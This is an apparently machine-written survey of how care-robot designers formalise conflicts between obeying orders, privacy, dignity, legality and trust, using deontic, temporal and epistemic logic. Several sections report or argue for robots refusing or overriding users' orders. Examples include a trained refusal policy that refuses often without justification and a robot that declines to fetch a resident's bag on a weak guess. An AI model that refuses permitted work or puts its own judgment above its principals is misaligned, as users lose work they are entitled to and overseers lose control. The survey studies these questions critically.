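# Formalising trade-offs between robot trustworthiness, human dignity, privacy, direct orders and legality

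## The problem and the logic it needs

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies ethical reasoning by computer systems. Much of it concerns robots that work close to people, in homes and hospitals. Such a robot should obey orders, keep within the law, respect privacy and human dignity, and deserve the trust of those who rely on it. These requirements usually agree, but when they conflict, somebody has to decide what the robot should do and state the decision precisely enough for a computer to follow and an engineer to check. Formal logic is the usual way to state it.

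### Two cases from care robotics

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that helps a person dress at home. The robot handles the clothing, tracks the person's limbs with cameras, recognises speech and can open or close the curtains through the home automation system. In the main example, an undressed user orders the robot to open the curtains.

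The direct order is a reason to open the curtains. Townsend and colleagues treat giving an instruction as an exercise of autonomy, a person's control over their own life, so the order has moral weight. Privacy is a reason to keep the curtains closed, because people outside could see in. Dignity counts on both sides, because exposure to strangers can injure it, and so can being overruled by a machine, as an adult, about one's own window. The law is also divided, since the UK regulation they cite for the legal side of dignity in care services covers both privacy and autonomy. Trustworthiness supports either choice too, because a user has reason to rely on a robot that follows instructions and on one that does not expose them. Refusing may itself upset the user. Townsend and colleagues conclude that the robot should refuse and explain why, but should open the curtains if the user becomes highly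 distressed.

The other case involves the ALMI project's robot, which *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses. The robot has wheels and an arm, and it supports a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its designers chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One task is to call emergency support when the robot detects the user lying on the floor. Suppose the user has fallen and does not want anyone called.

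Here the direct order favours making no call. Privacy does too, since a call passes on information about the user's health and may bring strangers into the home. Legal considerations conflict, because a duty of care favours calling while data protection law limits what the robot may disclose. Dignity also gives reasons on both sides, because in law it covers physical and mental integrity, and an injury threatens the first while overriding the user's refusal threatens the second. Trustworthiness depends partly on who is relying on the robot. A relative may have installed it so that a fall would not go unnoticed, whereas the user may have accepted it on the understanding that it would respect a refusal.

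Time matters more in this case than with the curtains, and a user who doesn't answer may be refusing or may be unconscious. Current designs therefore ask first, then escalate when a timer runs out. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) presents a four-legged robot for older adults that does this and shortens the timer if there are further signs of danger. The user must confirm a command to end emergency mode, so that one accidental word does not cancel the response.

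### Why designers write the rules down

International guidelines call for AI systems to respect privacy, autonomy and dignity, but Calinescu and colleagues point out that such broad principles give little guidance on what a particular robot should do in a particular situation. Engineers therefore look for proxies, which are things a robot can detect or do that stand in for an abstract value. Assent, the user's agreement when asked, is a proxy for autonomy that speech recognition can detect. A proxy leaves out part of the value, and Townsend and colleagues concede that a set of rules about privacy need not capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

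Designers could still build such decisions into the machine without giving it any representation of them. The standard vocabulary for this choice comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose 2009 paper *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* distinguishes machines by how ethics enters their operation. An ethical impact agent merely has consequences that matter morally, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as when a cash machine pays out the right amount or an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot near the ground. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommended that research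 aim for explicit agents, since full agents might never exist.

A dressing robot with a mechanical lock that holds the curtains shut during dressing would be implicitly ethical. It would protect privacy reliably, even when the user was in acute distress. If the robot instead stores the order, the user's state of dress and the relevant obligations, and derives from them what it ought to do, it is explicitly ethical. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) uses this term, which comes from Moor, for a system that considers right and wrong as part of making a decision. The boundary between the two is blurred. When people have written every exception in advance, the robot looks up a resolution more than it works one out, and Moor's description of sensitive judgement requires more than that.

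One reason for explicit rules is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Robots now work in changeable surroundings, and Dennis and Fisher argue that it has become harder to decide at design time what the right action will be. Their earlier paper, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), adds practical reasons. Ethical decisions usually involve several objectives, and a single quantity to maximise represents them badly. People also want to know why a machine did what it did. They may tolerate a satellite navigation system that picks a strange route, but they are less likely to accept a violation of their privacy that nobody can explain. Engineers can also check a written rule in ways they cannot check a disposition spread across the weights of a neural network.

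A robot that reasons with rules still needs learned components. *Ethics and Trust*, edited by Fisher, List and colleagues, is the report of a 2019 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It recommends using symbolic rules for ethical requirements, which people can often state easily in words, and neural networks for tasks such as recognising what is going on in a room. The weak point is the connection between the two, because a rule about undressed users depends on a classifier that may mistake a dressing gown for bare skin. The seminar's working group found it unclear, in theory and in practice, how such uncertain perceptions should feed into reasoning with rules.

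A more basic objection is that much of what people find obviously reasonable is hard to write down at all. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) lists this among the obstacles to checking autonomous machines. The difficulty is serious, but it affects implicit designs too. If a designer cannot state what the robot should do for a distressed user, leaving the decision to a lock or a neural network does not solve the problem and makes the omission harder to find.

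### Reactions, rules and principles

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides a machine's control into three layers, illustrated with examples from flying. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level responses to the surroundings, as an autopilot does. The rules layer holds explicit, symbolic descriptions of required behaviour, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer contains more abstract considerations, often with priorities among them, for exceptional situations that no rule anticipates. The paper calls this airmanship, the judgement expected of a good pilot.

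In a care robot, the reactions layer would stop the arm when it touched the user's shoulder. The rules layer would contain the instruction to close the curtains before dressing begins. The principles layer would have to handle a situation such as a stranger at the window shouting that the house is on fire.

The framework's designers say it is new in separating normal operation, in which the system follows its rules, from unusual situations, in which it must reason about whether to break them. In their example, a failing drone can either crash into a populated area or cross a prohibited boundary into an empty one. It should cross, and its operator should tell air traffic control. Townsend and colleagues instead write exceptions into the rule itself. The curtain rule already covers undressed and distressed users, so neither case needs the principles layer. Exceptions written into a rule are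 easier to check before the robot goes into service. Only the principles layer offers guidance for cases nobody anticipated, but the robot's behaviour in those cases is harder to predict.

The layers can also interfere with one another. The Dagstuhl group observed that obstacle avoidance takes precedence over explicit reasoning in many robots, which can cause the robot to violate a rule. A care robot might derive an obligation to go to a fallen user but stop two metres short because its collision avoidance treated the overturned chair between them as impassable. Examining the rules alone would not reveal this fault.

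### Obligation, permission and time

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, supplies the notation for the rules. It became a full branch of symbolic logic with the work of Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. One operator is enough to begin with. Write O(a) for the statement that the robot ought to bring about a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), in its revision of November 2026, sets out the traditional scheme that defines the other notions from this one:

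- Obligation: O(close curtains). The robot ought to close the curtains, for example before it starts to dress the user.
- Prohibition: O(not open curtains). The robot ought not to open them, which is what "forbidden" means.
- Permission: not O(not open curtains). The robot has no obligation to keep from opening them, so it may.

The position of "not" affects what the robot may do. "Not O(call)" means only that the robot has no duty to call for help, so it may still call, while "O(not call)" forbids the call. When a fallen user says no, the refusal may therefore either cancel the robot's duty to call or prohibit it from calling. The original ALMI rule treats the refusal as a prohibition for a limited time.

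Obligation also differs from necessity, although their logics are very similar. Whatever is necessary is true, but O(call) can hold even if no call ever takes place, because agents can violate their obligations. In the traditional scheme, O(a) and O(not a) also never hold together. Both running cases put that principle in doubt, and giving it up affects much of the rest of the logic.

It helps to keep obligations apart from facts. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, do this for the curtain case with two groups of variables. The robot's sensors settle the first group: whether the user has asked, is dressed, is highly distressed. The second group records what the robot ought to do. Part of the rule then reads

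asked and dressed implies O(open curtains)

and the robot, having sensed both facts, derives the obligation and passes it to a planner that works out the movements. If the curtains open at the wrong moment, an engineer can ask whether the robot sensed something false or whether the rule was a bad one.

An obligation with no time attached is hard to violate. A robot that ought to call for help, and has not yet done so, may always be about to. Temporal logic deals with this by adding operators that describe a run, meaning the sequence of states through which the robot and its surroundings pass. "Always" requires a condition to hold now and at every later moment. "Eventually" requires it to hold at some moment, now or later. "Within t minutes" sets a limit on the wait. In the care cases:

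- always (not (undressed and curtains open)): at no point in the run does the user stand undressed before open curtains.
- eventually (call): the robot calls for help sooner or later, and a call next Thursday would satisfy the formula.
- within 4 minutes (call): the robot calls before four minutes have passed, which is the limit in the ALMI rule.

The two kinds of operator combine, and their order changes the meaning. `O(within 4 minutes (call))` means the robot is obliged now to call within four minutes. Reversing the order gives `within 4 minutes (O(call))`, which means the obligation arises at some point in the next four minutes. This sets no deadline for the call itself, so someone lying on a kitchen floor could wait longer than four minutes before the robot calls.

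### Agents, models and proofs

Rules of this kind need a program that applies them. A common choice is a BDI agent, a program that selects actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The words are names for data. A belief is a stored statement about the world, a desire is a state of affairs that the program is set to bring about, and an intention is a course of action to which it has committed itself. For the fall case:

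belief (user fallen) and desire (user safe) leads to intention (call)

Fisher and colleagues remark that one could describe a thermostat in terms of goals and beliefs, but without any benefit. They think such descriptions are useful when the reason for an action matters as well as the action. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit, or because it has concluded that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident, and a regulator should treat the two cases differently. One care robot may fail to call because its speech recogniser mistook "please" for "leave", while another may recognise the word correctly but have a rule that puts every refusal above every injury. The two failures look identical from the outside, but the first robot needs a better microphone or recogniser and the second needs a better rule.

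Because a BDI agent's reasoning is explicit, engineers can examine it by model checking: an automatic search of every possible run of a model for one that breaks a stated property. If M is the model and P the property, the result they hope for is

M satisfies P

which means that P holds on all the runs of M. When it does not, the search returns a run that breaks it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for the ALMI robot in which the engineers have inadvertently let it finish its current task before it turns to an emergency. The checker produces a run in which the robot announces the meal, begins to fetch ingredients, and detects the user on the floor. Three ticks of the model's clock go by before it abandons the fetching. Two more pass before it obtains the user's assent and calls. That makes five, and the rule allows four minutes. A tester who only ever staged falls while the robot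 stood idle would have missed it.

The same method can check how an agent chooses between bad options. Dennis and Fisher (2018) discuss ETHAN, a BDI agent for unmanned aircraft. It receives candidate plans labelled with the principles each would affect, such as avoiding collisions or obeying the rules of the air, and ranks them by an ethical policy. Model checking showed that whenever ETHAN selected a plan that violated a principle, every alternative was worse under that policy.

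A result of this kind is verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, or that M satisfies S. Validation is the separate task of showing that S matches what users, carers and others want, and only S is a formula in that comparison. In the fall case, the first version of the ALMI rule forbade a call within four minutes unless the user assented, which an unconscious person cannot do. A robot could therefore follow the rule exactly, pass verification, and still leave an unconscious user on the floor for those four minutes without making a call.

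Dennis and Fisher encountered the problem in their own model of a smart home, which used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. They gave the lights being on a value of −1, because this uses resources, and people's safety a value of +10. Then they considered a fire at night. The occupants could leave only if they could see, and could see only if the lights were on. A bad consequence was therefore a means to their safety, so the system, applying the principle correctly, ruled out evacuation. They argue that stakeholders could easily have approved the model without noticing this, so they do not regard stakeholder approval as sufficient. They could not at first agree on a repair, but now lean towards treating the use of resources as a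 further effect of the lights, so that it is no longer a means to safety.

Software can help with validation if people write down their purposes as well as their rules. A second checking tool exposed the flaw in the ALMI rule by showing that no permitted run contained a call for an unresponsive person. The tool could detect this because somebody had recorded such calls as part of the robot's purpose.

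### Meaning, conflict and proof

People discussing "ethical robots" tend to conflate three questions that call for different methods: what each demand means formally, how the robot's designers should settle conflicts between the demands, and what anyone can then prove about the robot.

The question of meaning comes before the others, because whether some conflicts exist depends on how the terms are defined. In the dressing case, privacy could mean that the curtains stay closed while the user is undressed, or that nobody outside can see the user. Townsend and colleagues note that at night, with the lights off, the robot could open the curtains without exposing anyone, so under the second definition there would be no conflict.

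Where a conflict remains, people have to decide how to resolve it, and logic can only record their decision. Townsend and colleagues decline to rank their principles in general and rely on stakeholders to judge which matters most in a given setting. ETHAN's designers gave it an ordering for each context. These are choices about values, and a team could make them badly even if all its formulas were correct.

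Both must come before any proof, because a model checker needs a property to check. In the case of the fallen user, nobody can write that property until someone has decided what sort of order a refusal is and which of the robot's other duties it can cancel.

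## Direct orders

A direct order is an act by which an authorised person creates an obligation for the robot. For a person u and an action a, it has the form

if u has authority over a, and u orders a, then O(a), unless a stated condition fails

*Acts of Requesting in Dynamic Logic of Knowledge and Obligation* (Yamada, 2011) models an order as removing options from the permitted ones. In its example, you are in an office on a hot day and may open the window, turn on the air conditioner, or ignore the heat and keep working. Then your boss orders you to open the window. You could still do any of the three, but only opening the window is now permitted. O(a) holds when a happens in every permitted option that remains.

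The obligation does not depend on the listener's cooperation. As Yamada observes in *Logical Dynamics of Commands and Obligations* (2007), a refusal could not be disobedience if it made the command void. A robot's designer has to decide whether an undressed user's order to open the curtains creates an obligation even though the robot keeps them closed. If it does, and privacy merely outweighs it, the obligation is still in force once the user has dressed, and the robot should then open the curtains without waiting for a second order. If the "unless" clause stops the obligation from arising, the user has to repeat the order.

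Yamada assumes, for simplicity, that whoever issues a command has suitable authority. A home robot cannot assume this, since its microphones also pick up visitors, children and the television. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) separates commands from obligations. It treats a command as an "imposition" by one agent on another, and holds that the resulting obligation is often empty. A passer-by who shouts "open the curtains" through the window has issued a command but has no authority over the robot, so the robot has no new obligation.

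### What counts as an order

A request, unlike a command, leaves the listener the option of refusing. Yamada takes this distinction from the philosophers John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken, who point out that one can refuse an invitation but can only refuse to obey a command. The person who makes a request needs to know whether the listener will grant it, so a robot that has no duty to act may still owe an answer.

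Offers work in a similar way. If the robot asks the fallen user "Shall I call someone?" and the user answers "No, thank you", the user has declined an offer. This removes one reason for calling but does not forbid the call, and a duty of care could still require it. "Don't call anyone" is an order and creates O(not call). People who have fallen do not choose their words this carefully, so someone has to decide in advance how the robot should treat a "no" on its own.

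*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), on expressing obligations in temporal logic, distinguishes achievement obligations, whose content must hold at least once while they are in force, from maintenance obligations, whose content must hold at every moment they are in force. "Open the curtains" creates an achievement obligation, whereas "Keep the curtains closed while I'm dressing" creates a maintenance obligation, which the robot violates if it opens them for even a second. If the same user later orders the curtains opened halfway through dressing, the new order looks like an exception to the old instruction, but a user with unreliable memory or judgement may have given the old instruction to guard against later orders like this one.

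A recorded preference, such as a note that the user likes daylight in the morning, can help the robot interpret a vague order or choose a default, but it is not itself an order. Yamada (2008), in *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences*, uses separate operators for obligation and preference, because a command can change what somebody ought to do without changing what they want.

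### Five conditions for accepting an order

The standard list of conditions for the "unless" clause comes from *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015), which sets out five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a directive (an order or request). The table applies them to the undressed user's order.

| Condition | Question for the robot | The curtain order |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do it? | Yes, through the home automation system. |
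| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it, now and normally? | Yes, unless the curtain motor has failed. |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | Perhaps not, if the robot is guiding an arm into a sleeve. A short delay would be enough. |
| Social role | Does my role oblige me to do it? | Yes, if the user gives the order. No, if a passer-by does. |
| Normative permissibility | Does it violate any normative principle? | Yes, it violates privacy, though high distress would change the robot's decision under the rule of Townsend and colleagues. |

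Knowledge, capacity and timing are facts about the robot, and role is largely a fact about the household. All the contentious questions in the curtain case concern permissibility. Briggs and Scheutz implemented only one principle for permissibility, that any agent may decline an action that could harm someone.

Their rules for social role are more detailed. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation unless it concerns a goal reserved for administrators, and an administrator's wish creates one for the reserved goals. In a care home, a resident might have authority over the curtains, while only a manager has authority over the emergency contacts. But the rules start from what the speaker wants, which the robot may infer from an indirect remark. A user who complains that the room is dark could create an obligation to open the curtains without ordering it.

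A further rule determines whether the robot acts:

O(a) and not permitted(not a) implies goal(a)

In the traditional scheme the second clause would be redundant, because O(a) already rules out permission to do otherwise. Here the obligation comes from the speaker's role and the permission comes from the safety principle, so the two can coexist. When both hold, the robot does not adopt the goal.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, the robot detected with its sonar that there was no support ahead and refused. When the person repeated the order, it objected that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, which supplied an exception to the rule that walking over an edge may cause harm, and on the next order it walked. The robot accepted the promise without checking it.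 In the curtain case, a person could lift the refusal in the same way by saying "There's nobody outside", and the robot would need some way to judge whether that was true. Briggs and Scheutz present the demonstrations as proofs of concept and leave systematic testing to later work.

Townsend and colleagues' procedure lets the user insist only by supplying a new fact. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a responsible refusal needs reasons and, in some cases, a way for the user to override it. In their scheme, nobody can override a refusal made because the action is impossible or would endanger the surroundings, including other people. An emergency can justify overriding a refusal that protects the machine or its schedule. The user can override a refusal made on ethical, social or legal grounds if they understand that the action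 will violate a norm and accept liability for it. An undressed user could therefore calmly insist that the robot open the curtains, whereas under Townsend and colleagues' procedure the user would have to be highly distressed.

The scheme gives no clear answer for the fallen user. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a robot guide dog whose blind owner orders it to cross while a driver is running a red light. They hold that the owner should have no power to override the robot's refusal, because obeying would lead directly to serious harm. Yet in their summary table, users can override refusals that protect the users themselves. Either rule could apply to an order not to call for help after a fall, depending on how badly the user is hurt, which often nobody knows yet. The transfer of liability is also doubtful here, since someone with a head injury may be unable to accept it.

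### A robot that may refuse to fetch a bag

Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, apply the idea of refusal to a service robot that fetches items. The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dog training, where dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands. The robot deals with residents, staff and visitors, and items that may cause trouble include medication, wallets, medical records, knives and cigarettes. Fetching a knife can be unsafe anywhere outside the kitchen or dining room, and even in the dining room the robot should hesitate if the resident asking for it has a mental condition.

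The design has five steps. The robot holds global objectives, such as keeping people healthy, and works out the local objective, which is what the person wants now. It then infers how the person plans to get it, checks that plan against the global objectives, and looks for a way to resolve any conflict. In the main example, Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression, asks for help to relax and for a bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, and the home forbids smoking. The robot offers chewing gum that is within reach. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke, declines to fetch it, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

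The robot's inference is weak. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might hold a phone, and someone who wanted a phone would also turn down the gum and insist. In the curtain case, the ordered action itself causes the exposure, but here the robot refuses a harmless action because of a guess about its purpose. The design also assumes that Mohammed shares the robot's concern for his health, although he might choose to smoke if the decision were his.

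The entry is a proposal and reports no implementation or results. It suggests a simulation with hand-written objectives to see whether the robot fetches the bag or refuses, and then a video game in which one participant plays the resident and another plays the robot. Until someone runs such tests, the design is best treated as an account of what a robot would have to work out to refuse an order.

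Its most useful observation is that people accept a refusal more easily if they know the reason, but the reason may be private. If one resident asks for another's medicine, explaining why the robot won't bring it could reveal what the other resident takes. Tailoring replies to each person creates a similar risk. Paster and colleagues would have the robot simply tell a visitor that smoking is not allowed, but offer Mohammed alternatives suited to his mental health. Anyone who overheard both replies could guess that the robot held a medical record on one of the two people.

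### Opposed orders and withdrawn orders

Paster and colleagues concede that their framework gives no explicit guidance for several users with conflicting aims. Asaro (2006) had already raised this problem in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*. He begins with a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people, and asks whether the robot should obey its owner, the more powerful person or the one making the more ethical request.

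Yamada offers a way of recording the conflict. Your boss orders you to attend a conference in São Paulo, and your political guru orders you to join a demonstration in Tokyo on the same day. You could obey either but not both. Yamada labels each obligation with the authority behind it, and a robot could do the same:

`O_user(open curtains) and O_carer(not open curtains)`

The labels keep the two orders from combining into a single contradictory demand. The robot can use them to identify whose order it will have to disobey if it follows the other, but not to decide which person to obey.

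One solution is to give one person all the authority. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) describes JEEVES, a student design for a household robot whose rules followed the mother's priorities. A judge asked what would happen if she was drunk and made the wrong decision. In a poll of 172 people, about 60 per cent disliked the assumption that her intentions and choices were always good, and one respondent asked about two parents who disagree.

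The formula at the start of this section also allows authority to depend on the action instead. The user might decide about the curtains and a nurse about the medicine cabinet. This removes many conflicts, but not the one over the fallen user, where a relative has told the robot to call after every fall and the user now orders it not to. Both have a plausible claim to authority over that call. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics rank obedience below preventing harm, but they don't resolve this conflict either because they don't rank one person's order above another's.

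A different problem arises when one person changes their mind, because an order in Yamada's logic can only remove permitted options. If the user says "open the curtains" and then "no, leave them", the first order removes every option in which the curtains stay closed, and the second removes every option in which they open. No permitted option is left, and the authority labels can't resolve the conflict because both orders come from the same authority. Withdrawing an order therefore requires a separate operation that restores the options the order removed.

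With that operation, the obligation lasts from the order until its withdrawal, so a robot that has not yet opened the curtains by then has not violated it. A robot that has started opening them still has to deal with a half-finished action. "Stop" may mean leaving the curtains half open or closing them again, and only closing them makes sense if the user is undressed. Some actions cannot be reversed. If the user withdraws an order to call for help after the operator has answered, the robot can hang up, but the operator already knows about the fall. A designer may also make some orders harder to withdraw than to give. For example, the designers of the four-legged robot for older adults required a user to confirm the command that ends emergency mode.

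### How obedient a robot should be

A robot that obeys nearly every order is predictable. A user who knows that it will do what it is told can plan around it, and can stop it when it is doing something wrong. Slavkovik and colleagues recall an old example of an unpredictable robot, a household robot called Willie that agrees to bring a beer and later explains that it decided to do something else. Obedience also leaves decisions with people, who can answer for them.

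The case against starts from the fact that people give mistaken orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, made this precise. In their model a person and a robot have the same goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is. Each action has a list of features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The weights represent the person's preferences. At each step the person orders an action, usually but not always a good one, and the robot chooses whether to follow. The paper defines two quantities:

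obedience = the probability that the robot does what the person ordered

autonomy advantage = the expected value of (what the robot does − what the person ordered)

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. A robot with an accurate model can do better, because it learns the weights from past orders and picks the action with the highest expected value. On average it cannot do worse than by obeying, since the ordered action is always among its options. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

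The result depends on the robot having the right list of features. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features the robot knows. No weights make the middle action the single best, so the robot will never follow an order to take it. If the person also cares about a third feature, on which the middle action scores highly, the order was sensible and the robot is wrong to override it. In the dressing case, a robot that knew only about daylight and exposure might treat an order to open the curtains as a mistake, when in fact the user wanted to wave to a departing daughter.

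In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with superfluous features erred towards obedience and still gained an advantage. The paper gives a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each, whether preferences estimated from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often would not have, the robot probably lacks a feature and should obey. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

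Their robot may disobey an order only if the order does not serve the person who gave it. If the undressed user really prefers the curtains open, the robot opens them, even if the neighbours would object or the law would forbid it. Later work adds duties to other people. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) considers a rescue robot that comes across further victims on its way to the one it was sent to save, and includes moral considerations in how the robot plans whether to turn aside.

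*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) compared obedience with refusal by giving simulated robots commands of uncertain risk. When a robot always complied, 70.2 per cent of the risky commands ended in a safety violation. Refusing whenever the robot's estimate of the risk passed a fixed threshold reduced this to 25.8 per cent, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.5 per cent. However, the trained policy refused almost twice as often as the threshold rule, and a smaller share of its refusals were justified (78 per cent against 91). The simulation's designers set how often risky commands cause harm, so the 70.2 per cent is not an estimate for real homes, but the comparison still shows that the trained policy's extra safety came with more unnecessary refusals.

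Trained refusal was also less dependable in unfamiliar conditions. Four trained versions kept violations below 2 per cent with the kinds of simulated user used in their training. With new kinds of user and added disturbances, the rate rose to 8 to 11 per cent, and all four refused more often. This supports Milli and colleagues' caution about robots that rely on their own model of a person.

A robot that refuses only a fixed list of commands keeps much of the predictability of one that always obeys. Slavkovik and colleagues describe robots of this kind, with the list defined in advance by context, task or user. They consider the approach simple but not very robust, since the list will miss cases. That weakness may be acceptable in a private home. An entry such as "will not open the curtains while you are undressed, unless you are very upset" is short enough to explain to a user on the day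 the robot arrives, so the user can object before the situation arises.

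## Privacy

A robot can protect its user's privacy by keeping the curtains closed while the user is undressed, but engineers cannot check how well it protects privacy until someone defines a breach. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of privacy. Informational privacy is control over personal data such as faces, voices and routines. Contextual privacy is respect for social norms in sensitive spaces such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Decisional privacy is the right to refuse, pause or mute a device, so it partly concerns direct orders.

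Most formal work on privacy concerns information, and it has three definitions of a breach. Under the first, a breach occurs when an observer learns something they should not. Under the second, it occurs when what the observer sees depends on the secret, whether or not they work the secret out. Under the third, which the theory of contextual integrity uses, it occurs when information flows in a way that the norms of its context do not allow.

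### What an observer knows

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, has an operator K. "K_a(p)" means that agent a knows that p, and it holds when p is true in every situation that a cannot rule out. A neighbour therefore does not know that the user is undressed as long as, for all the neighbour can tell, the user might be dressed. The robot's obligation is

`O(not K_neighbour(undressed))`

*Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) adds a direction to the obligation operator, so that the formula also shows to whom the robot owes the duty. This helps determine who can waive it. The user can release the robot from a duty owed to the user, but a visiting relative normally cannot.

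K applies only to truths. If the robot wrongly reports that its user has fallen, a neighbour who hears the report does not know this in the logic's sense, but the user still has good reason to complain. *Timed Epistemic Knowledge Bases for Social Networks (Extended Version)* (2017) includes a separate belief operator for disclosures that may be inaccurate. It also attaches times to facts and knowledge so that it can express policies such as hiding an employee's location from their boss after work. A care robot could use the same method to let a nurse know where the user is during a visit but not at night.

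A harder problem is that agents in standard epistemic logic know every logical consequence of what they know. *Privacy by Design* (2014) gives the example of a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. Anyone who held the code would count as knowing the data, although in practice they could not work backwards to it. *Privacy Architectures* (2014) therefore counts as known only what a component can compute with its own deduction rules. The engineer then has to estimate what each observer can deduce, because a neighbour of thirty years can deduce more about a household than a passer-by.

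### What an observer can see

Suppose the robot closes the curtains whenever the user undresses and opens them again afterwards. Nobody can see in, but a neighbour who has noticed the pattern can tell from the closed curtains that the user is undressed. An engineer using the knowledge definition would find this breach only by crediting the neighbour with knowledge of the pattern. The information-flow definition needs no such assumption:

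for any two runs that differ only in the secret, the observer sees the same thing

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. The curtain robot lacks it because the position of the curtains varies with the user's state of dress. The robot would have it if it kept the curtains closed from seven to eight every morning, whatever the user was wearing, and ignored orders to open them during that hour. The user would then lose some daylight and some control over the curtains.

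In the fall case, strict noninterference would defeat the robot's purpose, because a call to a nurse must depend on whether the user has fallen. Practical policies therefore state which parties may learn from which others. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) studies policies that change during a run. When prohibitions take priority over permissions, one party's action must not change another party's information if the policy at that moment forbids a flow between them.

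Noninterference is difficult to achieve when a user tells the robot to stop sending heart readings to the nurse. The nurse can see that the readings have stopped and may infer that the user has withdrawn permission. The robot could hide the change by sending invented readings, but this would be dangerous and dishonest. A designer can use noninterference to identify the leak, but not to decide whether it is acceptable.

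### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as a right to appropriate flows of personal information, so a patient who tells a doctor something has not given up their privacy. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters that describe a flow: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes. Consent and confidentiality are two such principles. It may be appropriate for a robot to report a person's fall to a nurse, but a breach of privacy for the nurse to tell a neighbour.

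Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into temporal logic, with Nissenbaum as a co-author. Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, summarises the components of their model:

- **Agents** send and receive messages. In a home they include the user, the robot, the nurse and the neighbour.
- **Attributes** are types of information about an agent, such as location or heart rate. Agents can compute some attributes from others, as one can compute an age from a date of birth.
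- **The knowledge state** is a set of triples (p, q, t), each meaning that agent p knows attribute t of agent q.
- **Roles** belong to contexts, such as healthcare or friendship, and the role state records which agents hold which roles.

A message contains pairs (q, t), where t is an attribute of subject q. When the robot sends the nurse a message containing the user's location, the model adds the triple (nurse, user, location) to the knowledge state. Sending a message only adds triples, so the robot cannot later undo a disclosure. A run is a sequence of knowledge states, role states and actions.

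The norms are of two kinds, which *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) illustrates with examples from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A "may" norm permits a flow if some condition holds. For example, a hospital may disclose health information for treatment. A "must" norm permits a flow only if its condition holds. For example, disclosing psychotherapy notes generally requires the patient's authorisation. A message complies if it satisfies at least one applicable "may" norm and every applicable "must" norm.

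Here is a "must" norm for the care robot:

always, for every recipient r, user q, message m and attribute t:
if the robot sends m to r, and m contains attribute t of q, and t is fall data,
then r is q's nurse, and q's consent covers this flow

The neighbour is not q's nurse, so a message to the neighbour violates the norm. The recipient must hold that role when the robot sends the message, so a nurse who left the agency last month does not qualify. The norm must also specify q's nurse, because if it said only "r is a nurse", a neighbour who worked as a nurse at the local hospital would qualify.

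Attributes need similar care because they form hierarchies. If "fall data" includes video, the norm permits the robot to send the nurse footage of an undressed user on the bathroom floor. To prevent this, a designer needs to add a "must" norm about images. Even when a flow satisfies every norm of this kind, the robot only has permission to send the message. An obligation to send it has to come from another source, such as a duty of care.

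Temporal conditions can refer to the past, such as whether the user has consented, or to the future, such as whether the robot will tell the user about the disclosure. With future conditions, an action can meet all present requirements but create later ones that nobody can meet. Barth and colleagues call an action weakly compliant if it meets all present requirements, and strongly compliant if some continuation of the run satisfies the whole policy. Suppose a robot may share medical data on condition that it informs the user afterwards, but another rule forbids it to discuss medical matters with the user. Sharing the data would then be weakly but not strongly compliant.

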